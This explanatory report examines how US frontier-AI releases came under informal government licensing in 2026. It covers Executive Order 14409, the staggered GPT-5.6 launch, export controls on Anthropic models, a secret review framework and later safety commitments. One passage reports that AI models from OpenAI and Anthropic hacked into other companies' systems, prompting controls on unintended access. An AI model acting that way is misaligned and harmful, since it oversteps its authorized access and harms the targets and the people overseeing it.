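# Informal Licensing of Frontier AI: Whether It Can Replace Formal Regulation, and What It Does to the Pace of Innovation

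## What informal licensing is and how it differs from regulation

Under informal licensing, AI companies wait for government consent before releasing a model, although no law requires them to. Commentators also call this de facto licensing. In the United States, it took shape during 2026 and concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day.

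The release of GPT-5.6 Sol is a typical case. By late June 2026 OpenAI had the model ready and planned to release it to everyone, which no statute prevented. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of "trusted partners", explaining in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had asked it to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. In the same statement, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks.

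Whether OpenAI was waiting for a license depends on how "license" is defined, and people easily mistake several weaker legal arrangements for one.

### From promise to prohibition

The weakest arrangement is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also start their scale with them in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They think self-regulation is a good way to work out standards but probably not enough to enforce them.

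A duty to inform is somewhat stronger. Under a registration regime, a developer has to tell the government about a model but need not wait for an answer. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends registration as groundwork for later rules. A reporting duty also covers test results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a reporting duty for certain models, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

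The next approach is to set mandates, which are a form of regulation but not licensing. The law sets safety standards, and an authority punishes companies after they fall short, by naming them in public, fining them or, in serious cases, shutting them out of the market. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, roughly fit this approach. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes, and the attorney general could have sued them for damages.

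Under formal licensing, the law forbids an activity until the government permits it, and states who decides, by what criteria and with what appeal. Approval regulation is licensing in which permission depends on required tests, as with new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the tests should be paired with the power to refuse approval. A drug regulator can dictate how a company runs a trial because the company needs the result to reach the market. Without that power, the company has much less reason to test in the way the regulator wants. Most of the cost comes from the experiments and little from the agency's decision, a point often missing from arguments about red tape.

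In law, informal licensing belongs at the bottom of this scale with the promises, but in effect it may be close to the top. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for government access to certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order short of formal licensing. The text clearly supports this reading, since the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* looks at what officials and companies then did, and finds that the program is voluntary "in name only". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who has become a critic of it, reached the same view from the other side of politics. His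 description of the program as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). These readings are compatible, because the first is about the order's wording and the other two are about how officials and companies acted.

### A test for informal licensing

Informal licensing has to be identified by how companies and officials behave, because the wording of an arrangement can't settle whether it qualifies. An arrangement counts as informal licensing if, without a law requiring it, companies ask officials before releasing a model, officials can say no, and a company that refuses to comply faces consequences.

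Informal licensing requires that the government can say no to a model's release and that companies face consequences for refusing to comply. Without those consequences, the government is only giving advice. A government that cannot say no has only early access to new models, which some officials wanted in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

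OpenAI clearly asked first, in that it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. Accounts differ on how much power officials had to refuse. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, which leaves unclear whether that feedback was binding. But Quartz (2026) reports a memo to employees in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the government as approving access customer by customer. In July the administration reportedly gave a "green light" for the broad launch. OpenAI would not have needed one if officials were only advising, so they do seem to have had the power to refuse.

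The consequences of refusing are harder to establish, because a penalty is never imposed if everyone complies. Nobody fined OpenAI, but critics point to a precedent. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it, on two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Anthropic took both offline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that nothing beforehand had suggested the government might use those powers in this way. The Center for American Progress interprets the episode as an implicit threat to every later model. That is an inference about why OpenAI complied, and OpenAI gave a different reason, calling the limited preview the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. The test requires only a believable threat, whether or not it motivated OpenAI.

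Informal vetoes can also develop under a formal law. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after deployment. Regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. Registration was a formal duty from the start, but regulators gained the power to refuse it later, through practice.

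### What a formal license supplies

A licensing statute binds the official as well as the company. Informal consent may lack six things that such a statute provides, most of which follow from this.

- Published criteria. An applicant can read in advance what a model must satisfy. Under Executive Order 14409 a classified benchmark decides which models the process covers, and the White House has not published the review procedure that it completed in August.
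- A deadline. Someone has to say yes or no by a known date. The order offers the government a window of up to 30 days to examine a model, which is a period for looking and not quite a duty to answer.
- Reasons. A company that meets a refusal learns why, and can repair the fault or dispute it.
- Equal treatment. Like cases get like answers. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, and leaving out the Democratic one. This is a hypothetical, but no public rule would expose it.
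- Appeal. A court or another independent body can overturn the decision. Critics of the 2026 arrangement told of by Roytburg and Nolan complain that a company on the losing side has no legal recourse.
- Legislative authority. Elected lawmakers have decided that permission should be necessary and have set its limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust regime for tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing powers, export rules among them, might achieve some of its goals.

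A statute can oblige an agency to provide these six items, though real agencies miss deadlines and write vague criteria. Informal arrangements also vary in how orderly they are. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call* in May, just after Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order. They defended the draft's voluntary process, arguing that without it the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. If they are right, an unwritten license can gain some of the six items without becoming law, so it makes sense to ask about each one separately.

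The list leaves out testing because many formal licenses involve no product test, and an official could base informal consent on very thorough tests.

### Where the idea came from

Licensing for frontier AI began as a proposal for formal law, backed by a leading developer. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license all work on AI beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke those licenses, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

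*Frontier AI Regulation* made a fuller argument in July. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly through theft or open release. Penalties after the fact come too late for harms of that kind, so Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring permission beforehand. They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate, and they suspected it would be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that premature rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and then prove hard to change, and that an agency short of expertise might serve the companies it was supposed to oversee.

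Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he testified before the Senate again and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). According to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he called requiring government approval before release "disastrous". Thirteen months later his company was waiting for approval, though no statute required it.

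Government model testing developed separately and relied on promises. Biden's 2023 order led to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department housed in its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum that let the institute examine major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

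The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers. On their announced terms, they do not qualify as informal licensing, because the institute could examine and comment on a model but had no power to block its release, and a company that ignored its suggestions faced no penalty. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements for testing before deployment.

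### Training, release and access

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a license to deploy a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop one. They doubted that a deployment license would be enough alone. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer may use it internally for months or never sell it. A development license could therefore require developers to protect models against theft and to assess risks before training begins. Such rules are less common, but the United States requires a special certificate to fly experimental aircraft, and it requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections.

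At either stage, somebody has to decide which models need permission. Drug regulators approve a specific molecule, and Carpenter and Ezell count the lack of an equally clear unit among the main obstacles to approval regulation for AI. SB 1047 relied on a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They prefer rules that apply to large developers as organizations.

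Under access control, officials decide who may use a model, which for GPT-5.6 reportedly meant an initial 20 partners. This gives officials far more to decide than a release license does, because each customer requires a new decision, even though it seems milder than refusing a release. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* calls the outcome "de facto distribution authority". Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the voluntary process, accept that giving officials a say in choosing trusted partners lets them pick winners and losers.

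*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, raised a version of this worry before informal licensing began. It argued that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service, and that the proposed rules would concentrate power in the first group. The American measures of 2026 deal with release and access, and Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to get permission to train a model.

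### Release delay and the pace of innovation

Release delay is the time between a company's planned general release and the actual one. The pace of innovation is the rate at which companies develop new capabilities and useful products. A government can delay releases without slowing innovation. Suppose every new model waits 30 days for consent. Each model reaches the public 30 days late, but the interval between releases stays the same because the developer keeps training the next model during the wait. The interval lengthens only if reviews get longer each time or if waiting slows development.

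Informal licensing might slow innovation by reducing what developers earn. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers depend on the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves them less time to recover their costs. He adds that investors in data centers are counting on a nearly global market, not a hundred approved companies. Outside developers also lose time because they cannot build products on a model until they have access to it.

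Informal licensing could also slow innovation without causing a recorded delay, because a company that expects a refusal may drop a project or weaken a model before asking for approval. Even delays are hard to measure, since companies seldom publish their planned release dates. GPT-5.6 is an exception because Altman announced on the day of its limited preview that OpenAI had been planning an open launch instead.

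## How the US government came to decide on model releases in 2026

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 came partway through a series of government actions that began in April 2026 with another company's model. Between April and August, officials objected to one developer's customer list, collected testing agreements from three others, imposed export controls on two models and asked for a restricted launch of another. Signed texts or company statements document some of these steps. The evidence for others comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict.

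### Mythos Preview and the objection to wider access

The first restriction was a company's own choice. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a joint effort with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and others to secure critical software. Its members could use Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public because hackers might misuse it, and gave it to defenders so they could strengthen their systems first.

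The government wanted the model too, even though the Defense Department was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its software without conditions, and the administration was trying to blacklist it as a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to deploy the model inside the government. Both sides then confirmed a meeting on April 17. The White House called it "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), and Anthropic said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken part.

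Less than two weeks later, members of the administration told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos, according to an anonymous official cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* puts the resulting total at about 120, which is probably why The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal's original report, refers to 120 companies. The reported reasons for the objection were security and computing capacity. Anthropic declined to comment. As reported, the administration voiced its disagreement privately and issued no order.

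The objection doesn't seem to have lasted. According to a notice in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations, about twice the number that officials had reportedly opposed. The extension appears to have come before Anthropic introduced the successor model, Mythos 5. The officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have accepted conditions that neither side has published.

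### Testing agreements and a canceled signing

In May the Commerce Department expanded the voluntary testing that had begun in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*, a repost of a Verge article. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, five leading developers then had such agreements.

Some opponents of regulation considered this enough. The James Madison Institute took up a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which companies would show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before its release. Officials could then identify threats and coordinate a response without new legislation. Ball later criticized the administration's program, but he evidently did not object to early government access itself.

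Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Accounts of that draft conflict on whether the review was mandatory. The Next Web describes a mandatory 90-day review. The Verge, citing the New York Times, describes a voluntary one, in which companies would have shared models 14 to 90 days before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the leaked draft with the order Trump signed and finds them almost the same, except that 30 days had replaced 90. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing at the time, also treated the draft as voluntary. The Next Web is therefore probably mistaken, and Trump signed in June much the same policy he had turned down in May.

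Redrafting began within days. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a document index that the government produced in a later lawsuit. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but the index is a government document. One entry is a seven-page draft of the order dated May 24, three days after the canceled ceremony. The draft includes discussion between the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities.

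### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony, O'Brien of the Associated Press reports. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section but also acknowledges that advanced AI raises new questions of national security.

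Section 2 deals mainly with defending computer networks, but two of its provisions affect who can use new models. One directs officials to help state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The other gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry, where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they found and distribute fixes.

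Section 3 covers the release of models, and its clause (a) creates the classified benchmark. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) jointly lead the work. They must develop secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides whether a given model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers learn the results "as appropriate".

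A developer therefore cannot be sure from its own tests whether a model is covered, and has to ask. The threshold also considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process, at least on the order's wording.

CAISI, which had just gained three new agreements, has no named role in this process. The drafters had to consult its parent agency, NIST, but an intelligence agency was given the decision on each model.

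Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. And they could work with the government to choose those partners, who would get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

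The order's 30-day period ends when the other trusted partners receive the model, although press reports, including O'Brien's, usually describe it as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have exclusive access. A company could comply with the 30-day provision and still wait months between its limited and general launches.

The order calls for developers and officials to select partners together, but it doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. It also gives no criteria for choosing a partner beyond the general aim of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure.

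Under the disclaimer in clause (c), nothing "in this section" shall be construed to authorize a mandatory licensing requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws, so this is not a promise that the government will never block a model. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that felt mistreated could not sue under it.

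Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have used the order to create a mandatory license, because it invokes no statute that would support one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order came with no new money and that the review could miss risks if a major developer declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the time allowed was too short. Its report also describes a memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, as the government was becoming a large customer of the companies whose models it proposed to examine. The memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

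### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was available only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 was the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5.

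Anthropic took both models offline. It told customers that Mythos 5 was unavailable, apologized for the disruption and said it was working to restore access. Although the ban targeted foreigners, the general public lost access to Fable 5, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

The suspension also cut short security work by the people Project Glasswing was supposed to help. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, says many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses.

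Officials had voiced a disagreement in April, but this time they used a legal power, though an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that the export rules were a strained fit. The Center for American Progress calls the action a stark contradiction of the disclaimer that Trump had signed ten days earlier. The action did not literally contradict the disclaimer, which covers only what section 3 authorizes, because Commerce relied on separate powers. But the disclaimer had turned out to be a poor guide to how the administration would behave. The Center, a sharp critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar.

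The dispute ended in negotiation. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again, which had happened by early August. In its notice on Mythos 5, under a heading that announces the end of the export controls, Anthropic says it has restored access for "a set of US organizations, following the US government's approval". Even as the legal restriction ended, Anthropic described the model's return as something officials had approved, and at first it restored access only for some American users.

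### GPT-5.6 and the customer lists

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26. Neither the company's statement nor Altman's post that day mentions a legal power behind the government's request. The framework the executive order called for did not exist yet and was not due until August 1.

It is harder to tell how much choice officials left OpenAI, because its public statement differs from Altman's reported memo to staff. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, is closer to the memo. It describes partners whom the government had vetted and pressure from the administration.

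According to Bot Mutiny, the government's own index of records in the later lawsuit lists 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

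Judging from the index, a company sent the office a list of customers, and officials wrote back to say which could have the model early. The index does not name the companies, so only the date links this to OpenAI. It also does not show whether officials ever struck a name from a list. But the word "cleared" strongly suggests that officials approved the customers rather than merely noting a company's decision, and it fits Altman's reported memo well.

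The restricted phase of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. Axios reported the administration's approval on July 8, and the model became generally available on July 9. According to Forlini, Google said on July 21 that it had also made a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse that the Treasury had to form by July 2 appears to be the program called Gold Eagle. Its purpose under the executive order is to find and repair vulnerabilities, a different task from deciding when a company may sell a model. The two are connected because organizations need access to the strongest models to use them in this work, and officials had a say in who got that access.

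Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the records, asked for the terms that companies accept when they join, but the government's index lists no such record. It also asked for the legal authority behind Gold Eagle and the review framework, and the government cites only one record in answer, the draft executive order of May 24. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) states the nonprofit's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them. This is a plaintiff's description, but the emails in the index support the part about customers for models in early access.

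The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's notice about "the US government's approval" and with emails that clear customers by name.

### The August framework

On Monday, August 3, an unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported the statement first, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed it the same day. The official gave neither outlet any details of the framework's contents. A day later, Forlini was unsure whether the text was final. The index supports the official's statement, since it lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31.

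Reports differ on how much the companies knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans as saying that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be true if the companies saw an early version but not the final one. Semafor adds that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, which would mean that officials had mostly written down what they were already doing by July.

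Company representatives went to Washington on August 4 to review the arrangement. According to Forlini's sources, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies attended. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, but that the public would not learn which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one substantive detail, that lower-cost "open" models would be exempt.

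The secrecy went further than the executive order required. Trump had ordered a classified benchmark, and the threshold is secret too, but Axios notes that the order did not classify the framework itself. The White House official seemed to accept this, but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

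The timing made it look worse, because in July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. These incidents gave people outside the industry new reasons to ask what the government was testing for. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) was among the first publications to list what outsiders could not find out.

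By September the complaints came from both left and right. A coalition letter, reproduced in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could distort the market in their favor, and that Congress needed the text to write a law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

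### The lawsuit, and what happened after August

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The first batch of records was 132 pages long. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate in 2023 for safety reviews before release, received a copy and described it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, and he could learn little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

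The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four categories of documents, including the text of the framework. On October 30 the government refused the entire request, withholding 30 records (60 pages) and claiming that no part of them could be released. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

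The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". In August, however, an official had treated the document as unclassified but not for broadcast. Officials may have classified it after that and before the refusal, or they may have been referring to different parts of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

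The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The October 30 refusal is the latest known development, and no published version had come to light by early December.

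There is little evidence of how officials reviewed particular models after August. The best source is again the index, in which messages clearing trusted partners run until September 17, so officials were still vetting early users almost seven weeks after they finished the framework. The messages may stop there only because the government was answering a request from August and ended its search in September.

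Company statements provide little information about government reviews. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 for "a small set of vetted organizations", and on October 6 it opened a program in which security professionals can apply for three tiers of access. It presents both as its own arrangements. They resemble what officials asked of OpenAI in June, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way in April, before the government had any process, so a limited release does not prove that the government requested it. For most models released in the autumn, the public cannot tell whether officials examined them, for how long, or with what result.

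### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

On September 29 the administration added a second arrangement, this one public. Trump met technology executives at the White House and posted the text of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on his social media platform. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, is not on the list.

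The commitment has four points on how companies control their own systems. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their models work as intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). This wording is plainly a response to the summer's hacking incidents. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

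The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is legally voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, describes it as a path toward self-regulation and mostly welcomes it. Under the commitment, an auditor hired by the company reports on how well the company controls its models, whereas the August framework gives officials access to a model before other people have it. Nothing reported about the commitment suggests that a release must wait for an audit.

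The text gave no dates, and the parties set none for two months. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report of the meeting, which relied on an unnamed official and called the accord nonbinding. The White House published the commitments the same evening, so in this case the public soon had a document instead of only an anonymous account.

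By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House said the controls should monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

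The last item is less firm, saying only that each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by January 31 to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the companies have a date for hiring the auditors but the auditors have no date for finishing their work.

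## Why companies comply with requests that are not orders

OpenAI could lawfully have refused the White House's request to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. Whether a company in that position refuses depends on what it would lose by waiting and what it expects officials to do next. By June, officials had several ways to hurt a company that refused, although Congress had designed none of them to control when a model is released.

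### Export controls

Export rules normally work through published lists of goods and destinations. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a license for some transaction. The June 12 directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such a letter, and it applied to every foreign national in the world. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters more narrowly, to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

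Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, citing two legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines both. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some basis in fact, but it knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to control access by all foreigners, regardless of country or purpose.

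An export order could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer reads a controlled chip design in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada. The rule makes sense for designs because the engineer can take the knowledge home.

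It is much less clear that the rule fits an online AI model. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's code or trained parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares such access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

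Commerce would most likely reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is less skeptical than most and calls the legal authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He has suggested that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology when they contain information someone needs to make a controlled item. That theory is hard to apply here because Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

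Anthropic had no time to argue. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the 2018 act, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so any answer it sent out might have been an unlicensed export, and the only safe course was to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, presumably so that another order about foreigners would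 not also cut off Americans.

The law gives a company in this position few ways to object. It can apply for a license through the same online portal as other exporters, or appeal within the Commerce Department. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* notes, however, that the requirement stays in force until BIS sends another letter. Section 4821 of the act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. BIS therefore does not have to consult the public first, and a company cannot use that statute to ask a court to strike down the decision as arbitrary. It can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

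Anthropic did not make those arguments in court, but one of its customers did. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, claiming that the directive exceeded the export control statute. Anthropic negotiated instead. Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5 on June 26, and Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, which left Legion with little to ask a judge for.

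### Contracts and the "supply chain risk" designation

A government agency that is unhappy with a supplier can usually buy from another one. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a company of Anthropic's size could survive losing it. The department's "supply chain risk" designation was much more dangerous because it also affected what other customers could buy.

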